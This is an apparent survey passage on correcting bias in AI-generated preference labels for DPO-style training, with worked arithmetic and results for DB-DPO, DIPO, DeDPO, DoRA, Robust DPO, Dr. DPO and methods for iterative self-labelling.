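A model can also be its own teacher. The company Cursor had its coding model, Composer 2.5, review its own attempts against a list of common bugs, and used the written feedback to train it.

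## Trials of correcting AI labels with a small human sample

A developer can use a small human sample more directly than Liu and colleagues did in their eight rounds of curation. The developer gets AI labels for every pair and human labels for a random few, measures the AI labeller's error on the pairs that have both, and subtracts that error from the training loss. Xia and colleagues trace the approach to survey statisticians of the 1970s, who used cheap auxiliary information to make estimates from a small sample more precise.

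### The debiased loss

Suppose there are $M$ pairs, each with an AI label $a_i$ between 0 and 1. A random $n$ of them also have a human label $h_i$, which is 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. Write $\ell_i(t)$ for the DPO loss on pair $i$ with label $t$, in the same cross-entropy form as the earlier loss for soft labels. The debiased loss adds up three averages:

$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell_i(a_i)}_{\text{AI labels, every pair}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(h_i)}_{\text{human labels}}\;-\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(a_i)}_{\text{AI labels, same pairs as people}}.$$

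Because people judged a random sample of the pairs, the average loss under AI labels is expected to be the same on the sample as on the full set. The two AI averages therefore cancel in expectation, leaving the loss under human labels. This is true for any policy and any AI labeller, even one that is always wrong.

*Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023), which introduced this loss for classification, notes that it differs from simple mixing only in the factor on the last two averages. If that factor is $1/M$ instead of $1/n$, the formula uses human labels where they exist and AI labels everywhere else.

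Take 1,000 pairs with human labels and 3,000 without, so $M$ is 4,000. The loss is linear in the label, which means that all the losses on one pair can be combined into a single loss with an effective target. A human-labelled pair has a weight of 1/4,000 in the average over every pair and 1/1,000, four times as much, in the other two. Its target is therefore

$$a_i + 4(h_i-a_i).$$

When the AI labeller gives 0.9 and the person says 0, this comes to $0.9+4(0-0.9)=-2.7$. The result is too low to be a probability because it also compensates for three similar pairs that nobody checked, each of which goes into training with a target of 0.9.

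Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response on pairs like this one and the AI labeller always gives 0.9. The target for a human-labelled pair is 1.3 if the person says 1 and −2.7 if the person says 0, which averages −0.3. If people label a quarter of the pairs and the other three quarters keep the AI's 0.9, the overall average is 0.6, which matches the human preference. Simply mixing the human and AI labels would give 0.825.

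### The price in variance

Amplified targets make training noisier. If the policy's implied probability that the first response wins is currently 0.5, the gradient is 3.2 on a pair with a target of −2.7, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary human label of 0. An annotator's careless click therefore has more than six times the effect. Cross-entropy loss normally can't go below zero, but with a target of −2.7 it falls without limit as the policy grows more certain that the first response loses, so a large model could lower the total loss by memorising a few hundred human-labelled pairs.

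The cost is easiest to see when a developer only wants to estimate one number, such as the share of pairs in which people prefer the longer answer. Suppose people and the AI labeller each choose it about half the time. The table gives the number of plain human labels that would provide the same precision as the 1,000 human and 4,000 AI labels together:

| Agreement between AI labeller and people | Full correction | Best weight on the AI labels |
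|---|---|---|
| 50% | 571 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 870 | 1,136 |
| 80% | 1,176 | 1,370 |
| 90% | 1,818 | 1,923 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Full correction gives a better estimate than discarding the AI labels only when those labels agree with human labels more than 75% of the time. The three models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested agreed with people about 70% of the time. At that rate, the debiased loss removes the bias but gives a slightly noisier estimate than the human labels alone. That estimate is still far better than one with an uncorrected bias of 15 points, since the standard error with 870 labels is only 1.7 points.

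The last column multiplies both AI averages by a weight between 0 and 1. The estimate is unbiased at any weight, and in this example the best weight is 0.4 at 70% agreement and 0 at 50%. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) choose such weights from the data when they rank models in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. With enough data, their estimates are at least as precise as estimates from human labels alone. The debiased versions of DPO described next have no such weight.

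### Debiased DPO for language models

Xia and colleagues apply the correction to DPO and call the result DB-DPO. They allow for human-labelled pairs that come from an older dataset, with responses unlike those the AI labeller judged. The AI labeller's error on the old responses may then be a poor guide to its error on the new ones, so each human-labelled pair's correction carries the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{hum}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{hum}}(y_2\mid x)},$$

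where $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ and $\pi_{\text{hum}}$ are the models or writers that produced the two sets of responses. If $\pi_{\text{hum}}$ is unknown, a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart can estimate the ratio.

Their guarantee concerns the difference in reward between the tuned policy and the best policy under human preferences. Under some technical conditions, the difference is at most of order

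$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\;\|\hat w-w\|\right].$$

$N$ is the number of AI-labelled pairs, $v$ the complexity of the policy class, $\nu$ the rate at which the AI labeller and people disagree, and $\|\hat w-w\|$ the error in the estimated weights. Under weaker conditions, the first two terms have fourth roots, so halving them takes 16 times the data instead of four. Because the bound depends on the ratio $\nu/n$, a labeller that disagrees with people half as often needs half as many human labels for the same bound. Errors in the weights also matter less when the labeller is good.

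The bound is too loose for choosing a sample size because it divides by $\epsilon$, the minimum probability that the starting model is assumed to give any response. A 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so $\epsilon$ can be no larger than that. The guarantee also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that both sets of pairs have the same distribution of prompts.

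A second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), drops Bradley-Terry. It builds on earlier work that maximises the probability that the policy's response beats the reference model's, minus the usual penalty. A unanimous preference then counts as 100% instead of implying an infinite reward. One round of DIPO goes as follows:

1. For each of a fresh batch of prompts, the policy writes one response and the reference model writes two.
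2. The AI labeller gives the probability that the policy's response beats each of the others. The average is a first estimate of the policy's win rate.
3. On the human-labelled pairs, the method averages the AI label minus the human label. Each pair counts more if the current policy and the reference model would be likely to write its responses.
4. It subtracts this estimated bias from the win rate and updates the policy to raise the result.

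The estimated win rate is doubly robust, meaning it converges to the right value if either the AI labeller's preference probabilities or the model of how the human-labelled responses arose is correct. Xia and colleagues also prove that a version of the estimate has the smallest possible variance. That result applies only to measuring a fixed policy, and it requires far more AI labels than human ones and a labeller whose probabilities converge to people's. A biased labeller does not meet the last condition. For the policy that DIPO trains, their bound still has a term of order $\sqrt{v/n}$ that a better labeller does not reduce.

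### Experiments with stand-ins for people

Xia and colleagues tested both methods on three tasks, planting a different bias in the AI labeller for each. The "human" labels in all three tasks also came from a model, though Xia and colleagues acknowledge this for only some of their experiments.

| Task | Stand-in for people | Planted bias | Agreement with the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Sentiment reward model | Picks the first response if both are about equally positive | 63.0% |
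| Reddit summaries | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Picks the longer one if they differ by more than 4.5 words | 63.1% |
| Dialogue | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Picks the response it finds much likelier to have written itself | 67.1% |

The policies were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. By default, 20% of the pairs had the stand-in's labels. The policies' outputs were judged against the starting model's outputs for reviews, the dataset's reference summaries for summarization, and the dataset's preferred replies for dialogue. GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in training, served as a second judge.

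| Task and judge | DPO, mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO, stand-in's labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Haiku | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Haiku | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction recovered between 29% and 55% of the performance lost to biased labels. It also made better use of the stand-in's labels. On summaries judged by Haiku, DB-DPO won 73.4% of the time with 10% of the pairs labelled by the stand-in, while mixing won 72.5% of the time with 30%. Each figure comes from one training run. The margin of error is about one point for reviews and summaries and two for dialogue, so the dialogue gains could be due to chance.

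Mixing is a weak baseline because it adds thousands of labels with a known bias to a smaller number of good ones. The main comparisons don't include a policy trained only on the stand-in's 20% of the labels, so they can't rule out that a developer would do as well or better by discarding the AI labels. The earlier arithmetic suggests this might be true at 63% agreement.

DIPO's results are less steady:

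| Task and judge | Uncorrected | DIPO | DIPO+ | Stand-in's labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, sentiment model | 70.2% | 73.5% | 86.8% | 89.5% |
| Summaries, Haiku | 65.6% | 69.8% | 75.8% | 78.3% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 67.7% | 67.0% | 72.2% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Haiku | 58.8% | 60.6% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 54.7% | 57.1% | 57.6% | 59.1% |

DIPO brought no gain on summaries judged by GPT-6 Luna. Its result got worse with more good labels, falling from 68.2% when the stand-in labelled 5% of the pairs to 63.5% at 30%.

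DIPO+ looks much stronger. It adds a second estimate of the win rate, based only on the human-labelled pairs. Adding this estimate at full weight doubles the reward side of the objective but leaves the penalty unchanged, which, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Some of the increase from 73.5% to 86.8% on reviews may therefore come from the relatively weaker penalty. Running plain DIPO with half the penalty would be an easy way to check.

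The weights for differing responses mattered little. Setting the classifier's ratio to 1 lowered DB-DPO's win rate on summaries only from 74.6% to 74.0%. The DIPO researchers also clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25 because a wider range made the results worse. Ackermann and colleagues had flattened their weights for the same reason. The theory in both cases is about full-strength weights, which nobody has managed to use on language models.

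### DeDPO and image generators

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* uses real human labels and includes a baseline trained on those labels alone, but its models generate images rather than text. Its AI labeller, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, gives weight to coherence and consistent style and undervalues photorealism, which matters more to people.

The method, DeDPO, uses the debiased loss as written above. The analysis bounds the error in the policy's implied log-odds, $\hat f$, relative to the best achievable, $f^*$:

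$$\|\hat f-f^*\|_2^2 \;\le\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac1M\right) + O\!\left(\|\hat\gamma-\gamma^*\|_4^2\;\|\hat a-a^*\|_4^2\right).$$

Here $\hat a-a^*$ is the gap between the AI labeller's probabilities and people's, and $\gamma^*$ is one divided by the probability that a pair gets a human label. The last term is the product of the two errors, so it vanishes if either is zero. When the developer chooses the human sample at random, $\gamma^*$ is known (it is 4 in the example), and the policy can still converge to the right answer even if the labeller never improves. If people label some kinds of pair more often than others, the developer has to know or estimate the probability for each kind.

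The $1/M$ in the bound makes AI labels look as valuable as human ones. The hidden constant, however, grows with the square of the amplification factor. If the human sample stays at 1,000 pairs while the developer adds AI labels, the factor rises in step with $M$ and the bound gets worse. In the experiments, a larger AI-labelled pool helped slightly up to about 39,000 pairs and hurt at 99,000. (The added pairs were also of lower quality, and training on human labels throughout got worse as well.)

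The main runs used 1,250 pairs with human labels and 3,750 without. The image generators were Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The scores below come from PickScore, a reward model trained on real users' choices between images. The standard deviation over 15 random seeds was at most 0.017.

| Generator and dataset | 1,250 human labels only | Human and AI labels mixed | DeDPO | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
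| SD 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| SD 1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.71 | 21.61 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

On Pick-a-Pic, where the AI labeller agreed with people on 83% of pairs, DeDPO clearly beat both mixing and human labels alone. On HPDv2, agreement was 93%, which left little bias to correct, and DeDPO's gain over mixing was no larger than the variation between seeds. The training pairs had also been selected partly using PickScore. When pairs were selected at random, DeDPO's lead over mixing for SD 1.5 shrank from 0.20 to 0.06, although a different reward model still ranked DeDPO first much more often.

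For each comparison, about 20 human raters also judged around 800 pairs of images without knowing which model had made them. Excluding ties, they preferred DeDPO to mixing 57.3% of the time for visual quality, 54.1% overall, and 53.4% for how well the image followed the prompt, though this last result isn't significant. They preferred the generator trained on 5,000 human labels to DeDPO 54.0% of the time overall, so DeDPO came close to matching it with a quarter of the human labels. The raters did not compare DeDPO with the generator trained on 1,250 human labels alone.

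Each training batch in the runs held equal numbers of pairs with and without human labels, so each human-labelled pair came up three times as often as an AI-only pair. The correction therefore had to be multiplied by only 2, not 4. In the worked example, this changes the target from −2.7 to −0.9, and the average is still 0.6. The equal split also gives the AI labels less influence. For the single share in the earlier table, the data's value at 70% agreement rises from 870 human labels to 1,071.

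Very inaccurate AI labels can still make results worse than using the human labels alone. When the researchers flipped AI labels at random until only half were right, DeDPO scored 21.65 on Pick-a-Pic with SD 1.5 and mixing scored 21.56, both below the 21.76 reached with just the 1,250 human labels. The paper says it offers no guarantee against this kind of loss. But the rate of agreement with people doesn't fully determine the result. Labels from CLIP, an older image-and-text model, also matched people only half the time, yet DeDPO trained with them came close to its result with Qwen2.5-VL.

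The method in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) came closest to DeDPO, scoring 21.85 against 21.91. It protects against a different pair of errors from DeDPO, since its policy converges correctly if either the preference model or the reference policy is right. It took more than twice as long to train because it generates new images during training.

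### Why the labeller must not have seen the human sample

The correction estimates the AI labeller's error by comparing its labels with human labels on the same pairs. Suppose a developer first trains the labeller on those same 1,000 human labels and it memorises them. The AI and human labels on these pairs then match, so the estimated error is zero, even though the labeller may still be wrong on a fifth of the other 3,000 pairs. The debiased loss reduces to ordinary mixing, and the developer could not detect this from the training data.

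*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* calls this double-dipping and tests a case in which the image generator being tuned labelled its own pairs. Mixing scored 21.79 with these labels, higher than with any others, but the correction raised the score only to 21.84. With Qwen2.5-VL's labels, the correction raised it from 21.71 to 21.91.

This problem affects several of the cheaper labelling schemes. Tao and Li's small labeller and the one Afzali and colleagues used both learned from human labels, so correcting either would take human labels it had not seen. The usual remedy is to split the human sample in two, train one labeller on each half, and measure each one's errors on the other half. Xia and colleagues do this for the classifier that estimates their weights. Choosing the labeller's prompt by its agreement with the human sample causes a milder form of the same problem, since the chosen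 prompt will agree a little better with that sample than with other human labels.

### How much human labelling a judge can save

Even a perfectly executed correction saves only so much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit for evaluation, where the aim is to estimate one model's score, such as its accuracy or win rate, from a few human verdicts and many from an LLM judge. Let $\rho$ now be the correlation between the human verdicts and the judge's. If all verdicts are right or wrong and the human sample is random, then for every unbiased method

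$$\frac{\text{effective number of human labels}}{\text{actual number}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

however many AI verdicts there are. They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half whenever the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. The best possible saving is then a factor of two. This describes the frontier, where a new model is often better than any available judge.

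High agreement doesn't guarantee even that much. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. A judge that catches every wrong answer but rejects one correct answer in nine is right about 90% of the answers, yet it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1.8. A judge that approves every answer is also right 90% of the time, but it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

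On a knowledge test and a chat benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found that the limit on label savings exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge state a probability helped somewhat. The limit is also higher if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could cut the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four.

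Only part of this result carries over to training. Savings still depend on the correlation between AI and human labels, because labels enter the gradient of the debiased loss linearly, so at each step the correction estimates an average like a win rate for every parameter. The factor-of-two limit doesn't carry over, because it depends on comparing the judge with the model it evaluates. For estimates of how often people prefer the longer answer, when the true share is near half, the limit on savings depends only on how often the AI and human labels agree. It is a factor of 1.19 at 70% agreement, two at about 85% and 2.8 at 90%. Disagreement lowers this limit equally whether it comes from the AI labeller's bias or from people's inconsistency, so noisy crowdworker labels are a poor basis for a correction.

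The theorem also covers only methods that ignore the content of prompts and responses. A policy or reward model uses that content, so it can learn from AI labels what a competent answer looks like and use human labels mainly to make adjustments. This might save more human labels than the formula allows. DeDPO appears to do so, since 1,250 human labels with AI help matched 5,000 on PickScore, while the formula, at 83% agreement, would make them worth closer to 1,900. However, matching 5,000 labels was not a demanding test, because quadrupling the human labels raised the SD 1.5 score by only 0.12 on Pick-a-Pic and not at all on HPDv2.

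A correction can also go out of date when the policy shifts, because the human sample measures the AI labeller's error only on particular responses. Sargent and colleagues prove a related result for rankings. If the judge is imperfect, reducing random human checks to nothing makes the results unreliable.

Finally, a slightly biased loss is acceptable in training if it gives a better policy. *ABC-Align* (2026) deliberately accepts some bias to get past the factor of two. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics with Llama 3.2 3B, it outperformed the alternatives at every share of true labels, and its lead was widest where those labels were scarcest. However, mathematical answers can be checked, and a developer working with human preferences would find it harder to tell how much bias the method had reintroduced.

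## Trials of reweighting training data towards the human distribution

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, so that examples resembling what people prefer have more influence on the policy. Unlike the corrections above, which all need human labels on some of the pairs that the AI labeller judged, it needs no new labels. Ackermann and colleagues used similar weights to keep a reward model matched to a changing policy, but here the weights are meant to bring a synthetic dataset closer to the human distribution.

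### DoRA step by step

Many datasets pool responses from several sources. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, call the resulting mismatch a mixture response shift. They write the distribution of responses to a prompt as

$$P(y\mid x) = s_0\,Q_0(y\mid x) + s_1\,Q_1(y\mid x) + \dots + s_{n-1}\,Q_{n-1}(y\mid x),$$

where $Q_0$ produces the responses people prefer, the other $Q_i$ are sources such as language models, and the shares $s_i$ add up to one. Their method, DoRA, tries to train the policy as if more of the data came from $Q_0$:

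1. Train a small classifier to estimate the probability $c$ that a response comes from the preferred source. Its positive examples are the responses that the dataset marks as chosen, and its negative examples are the others.
2. Turn the probability into odds, $c/(1-c)$. For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds, the odds equal $Q_0(y\mid x)/Q_i(y\mid x)$. A response with $c = 0.8$ is four times as likely to come from the preferred source as from the other one.
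3. Combine the odds of all $n$ responses to the prompt into one weight. With sources of equal size, this is
$$h = \frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{c_i}{s_i(1-c_i)+1/n}.$$
The added $1/n$ keeps the weight below $n$.
4. Train the policy on batches of $B$ prompts with the loss
$$\lambda\log\left[\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\,h_j\ell_j/\lambda}\right],$$
where $\ell_j$ is the ordinary loss on prompt $j$ and its responses.

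If a prompt has four responses from equally common sources, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the terms in the sum are 2.67, 1.33, 0.44 and 0.44, so the weight is 1.22. Without the added $1/n$, the weight would be 5.5, and changing the first probability from 0.8 to 0.99 would raise it to about 100.

The loss in the last step comes from distributionally robust optimization, which trains for the worst case among all datasets that are close to the real one. The worst case gives extra weight to examples with a high loss, but mislabelled examples also tend to have a high loss, so the weight $h$ is meant to reduce their influence. Suppose the prompt above has a loss of 1 and another prompt has a loss of 2 but a weight of 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the robust loss alone would give the second prompt 73% of the influence on the update, while DoRA gives it 25%.

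### Results with GPT-4o as the judge

Zhu and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on Anthropic's dialogue pairs, on summaries of forum posts and on UltraFeedback. To create a mixture, they added two responses from Mistral 7B Instruct to each original pair and scored the responses with reward models. They combined DoRA with three losses that can use more than two responses: RRHF, LIRE and a version of DPO for rankings. For dialogue and summaries, GPT-4o compared each policy's responses with the dataset's preferred ones on 400 test prompts. The table gives win rates without and with DoRA.

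| Loss | Dialogue, Mistral | Dialogue, Llama | Summaries, Mistral | Summaries, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for rankings | 75.0% → 78.0% | 81.0% → 82.5% | 53.3% → 55.3% | 54.5% → 59.0% |
| RRHF | 76.5% → 79.8% | 43.8% → 44.5% | 70.0% → 72.0% | 70.8% → 74.0% |
| LIRE | 72.8% → 84.0% | 82.0% → 84.5% | 82.5% → 81.0% | 82.5% → 83.8% |

Eleven of the twelve win rates rose, typically by two or three points. With 400 prompts, the margin of error for a difference is about six points, so only LIRE's 11.2-point gain on dialogue is convincing by itself. But the consistent direction suggests a small real effect.

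Reweighting had less effect on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell slightly for the ranking version of DPO, from 18.80% to 18.27%, hardly changed for RRHF, and rose from 28.74% to 31.28% for LIRE. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the classifier struggled because UltraFeedback's chosen responses come from many models, whereas DoRA assumes a single preferred source. This assumption seriously limits DoRA because synthetic data from mixed sources is common.

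They also tested the weights and the robust loss separately, on Mistral:

| Training | Dialogue: DPO | Dialogue: RRHF | Dialogue: LIRE | Summaries: DPO | Summaries: RRHF | Summaries: LIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 75.0% | 76.5% | 72.8% | 53.3% | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Robust loss only | 76.0% | 77.0% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 52.8% | 70.0% |
| Weights only | 74.5% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 55.0% | 48.3% | 78.3% |
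| Both | 78.0% | 79.8% | 84.0% | 55.3% | 72.0% | 81.0% |

For LIRE on dialogue, the weights account for most of the gain, and the robust loss alone made results worse. For RRHF on summaries, the weights and the robust loss each lowered the win rate by about 20 points when used alone, but together they raised it by two points. The theory does not predict this, which may mean that these runs were sensitive to small changes in the loss. Training with the same weights shuffled among the prompts would show whether the classifier's judgments matter or whether any uneven weights would have done as well.

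### What the classifier learns

In the dialogue data, language models wrote both the chosen and the rejected responses and people only picked between them, so there is no separate human source for a classifier to recognise. A classifier trained on such pairs instead learns how often a given kind of response is labelled "chosen", so it is a crude reward model that scores one response at a time. If an AI labeller made the choices, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, the "human-preferred" distribution is the one that labeller prefers.

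The weights can't help in the earlier length example. The classifier rates long answers higher, but every pair has one long and one short answer, so all pairs receive the same weight. More generally, a weight averages over all the responses to a prompt. If the responses have equal shares in that average and the same classifier scores them all, the weight does not depend on which one is labeled the winner. DoRA can then reduce the influence of a wrong label only if the responses as a group look unlike the preferred ones.

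Another problem is that the two added responses came from one model, so a classifier can separate them from the chosen response by style, regardless of quality, much as Li and colleagues' classifier distinguished between models. A related concern comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which found that superficial features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models, but −0.12 with people's.

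One of Zhu and colleagues' own examples shows that an answer can resemble the preferred one more closely and still be worse. When a user asks how to make pizza dough, the dataset's preferred answer is a short recipe of flour, salt and water. The LIRE policy without DoRA lists flour, salt, yeast, water and oil. With DoRA, the answer is shorter and closer to the preferred one, but it omits yeast and still includes a step for letting the dough rise.

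GPT-4o's win rates can't show whether DoRA moved the policies closer to human preferences, for the reasons given earlier about AI judges. They also don't measure how close a policy is to the source of the preferred responses. Ignoring ties, a policy that exactly reproduced the distribution of the preferred responses would win about half of its comparisons with them, so a rise from 72.8% to 84.0% may mean that the policy moved further from that distribution. The extra wins may be real improvements, but only human judges could confirm that.

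A later method, *DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), did get a human test. It takes reweighting to an extreme by keeping only 5% of the examples. *DEFT* counts how often each token appears in chosen and in rejected answers, and subtracts one frequency from the other. An example scores low if the untuned model gives little probability to the tokens typical of chosen answers, and the lowest-scoring examples are kept for training. The training loss also includes this score.

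DEFT cut training time from almost 49 hours to just over three. With DPO, it raised the average score given by a separate reward model from 70.61 to 72.67. On 500 test prompts, annotators who didn't know which method had produced each response preferred DEFT's more often than the original methods', although many comparisons were ties. These human judgments are better evidence than an AI judge's verdict. But a different filter that kept the same amount of data scored 70.51, almost the same as training on everything, so the dataset must contain a lot of redundancy. The result doesn't show that word frequencies identify what people value.

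### Robust DPO and Dr. DPO

Other methods cope with wrong labels by changing how much examples influence training. Robust DPO, a modified loss from Chowdhury and colleagues, assumes that each label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. Compared with ordinary DPO, it strengthens the update on every pair by the same amount, $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Because it doesn't identify the wrong labels, it also strengthens the updates in the wrong direction, but the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in a film-review task, the average reward after 1,000 steps was 0.99 with Robust DPO and 0.88 with ordinary DPO.

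Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, tries to work out which labels are wrong. Its loss is

$$-\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell/\tau}\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss on a pair and $\tau$ is a setting with a default of 1. The minus sign in the exponent makes it the opposite of DoRA's robust loss. For two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, Dr. DPO multiplies their influence by 1.42 and 0.58, while DoRA's loss with equal weights multiplies it by 0.58 and 1.42. Dr. DPO treats a high loss as a sign of a bad label, and DoRA treats it as a sign of something still to learn. Without human labels, a developer can't easily tell which is right.

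Wu and colleagues randomly reversed preference labels in Anthropic's dialogue data and tuned Pythia 2.8B on the result. The first two columns below show the share of test pairs on which the policy's implicit reward matched the human choice. The last two show the policy's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by GPT-4.

| Method | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, 40% reversed | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, 40% reversed |
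|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO has the best figure in every column. However, its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was five points higher after the researchers corrupted 40% of the labels, even though the model had become much worse at predicting people's choices. GPT-4's judgments are evidently a poor measure of how well the model learned human preferences from the noisy labels.

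Zhu and colleagues compared both methods with DoRA on the original dialogue pairs. Robust DPO had the highest win rate with Mistral, 77.8% against DoRA's 75.4%, while DoRA had the highest with Llama, 75.4% against 74.2%. The standard deviations were between one and two points, so neither robust DPO nor DoRA is clearly better.

A fixed flip rate is a poor description of systematic bias, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect to be concentrated in certain kinds of prompt and sometimes shared between raters. The length example shows what happens when a method built for random flips meets a consistent lean. The table gives the share of long answers from the optimal policy, with $\beta = 0.25$, $\tau = \lambda = 1$ and all of DoRA's weights equal to 1:

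| Training loss | Human labels (60% favour long) | AI labels (75% favour long) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 83.5% | 98.8% |
| Robust DPO, assuming 10% flips | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 100% | 100% |
| DoRA's robust loss | 69.2% | 90.0% |

Robust DPO, assuming that 10% of labels are flipped, corrects the 75% to $(0.75-0.1)/0.8 = 81\%$, which is further from the human figure of 60%. Dr. DPO at its default setting maximises the average probability of the labelled winner. It does this by always favouring the majority choice, so even a real 60–40 split becomes unanimous. This is sensible if the minority labels are mistakes, but not if they are the views of 40% of people.

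DoRA's loss brings the AI-labelled policy closer to the human one only because it halves every score gap, including those that reflect good preferences. Doubling $\beta$ would give exactly the same result. If the labeller's bias puts the probability of preferring a response on the wrong side of one half, none of these methods moves it back.

Letting the error rate vary between pairs doesn't necessarily help. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is unrealistic to assume errors are unrelated to content. Its method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from features such as the two responses' average length and how much their lengths differ. If the estimate rises above one half, training can reverse the label. But the features deliberately ignore which response is longer. The labeller in the earlier example erred on half of the pairs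 where the worse answer was longer and on none of the others. If the pairs are otherwise alike, FA-DPO would estimate a 20% error rate for both groups.

### Drift over repeated rounds

The data so far have been fixed, but many developers train in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes new responses, a reward model or the policy itself labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the new pairs. This reduces response shift, but it also means that a labeller's bias can affect training in every round.

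Suppose people are evenly split between long and short answers, but the labeller picks the long one 55% of the time. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, with $\beta = 0.25$, the optimal share of long answers rises from 50% to 69%, 83%, 92% and 96% over four rounds. Each round penalises departure from the previous policy rather than the original one, so four rounds have the same effect as a single round with a quarter of the penalty. In practice the drift should slow, because fewer pairs will contain both a long and a short answer.

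Experiments have found this growth in response length. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), responses after three rounds were almost three times as long as GPT-4's, and the length-controlled win rate was 12%, far below the raw win rate. Adding a length penalty raised the length-controlled rate to 50.5%. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a policy labeled its own responses. The preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, and subtracting a small amount of reward per character changed this difference to −21 characters.

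*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) takes a more favourable view of self-labelling. It analyses a model that uses its own log-probability as the reward, $r_t(x,y) = \log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, if one answer starts with 60% of the probability and the alternative with 40%, the first has 69% after one round and 84% after two. This helps when the most likely answer is usually right. On a matter of taste, it only removes the less common answer, and no round adds information about people.

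Repeated retraining isn't harmful in itself. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained the reward model in every round on updated feedback from the AlpacaFarm simulator. Over-optimisation tended to decrease as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences, though the gains shrank over time and policies often failed to recover from early damage. This setup differs in that each round's feedback came directly from the simulator whose preferences the reward model was meant to learn.

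### Preference Feature Preservation

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, try to stop the drift without naming a particular bias such as length. They record the mix of reasons for which responses win at the start, and hold later rounds to the same mix. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 10,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback and infers why each winner won. It picks one of five features in each of five categories: style, tone, harmlessness, the user's background knowledge, and informativeness. The options for style, for example, are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency.
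2. A classifier for each category learns to predict the feature from the prompt alone.
3. For each new batch of prompts, an algorithm adjusts the predictions as little as possible while making their overall mix match the original one.
4. GPT-4o turns each prompt's features into two differently worded instructions, and the policy writes one response under each.
5. The policy labels the pair with its own implicit reward and trains on it with DPO.

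The third step matters because the classifiers are right only about 50% to 70% of the time and over-predict common features. For example, depth was the deciding kind of informativeness in 65% of the original pairs, but the classifier predicted it for 82% of new prompts. The adjustment reduced this to 61%.

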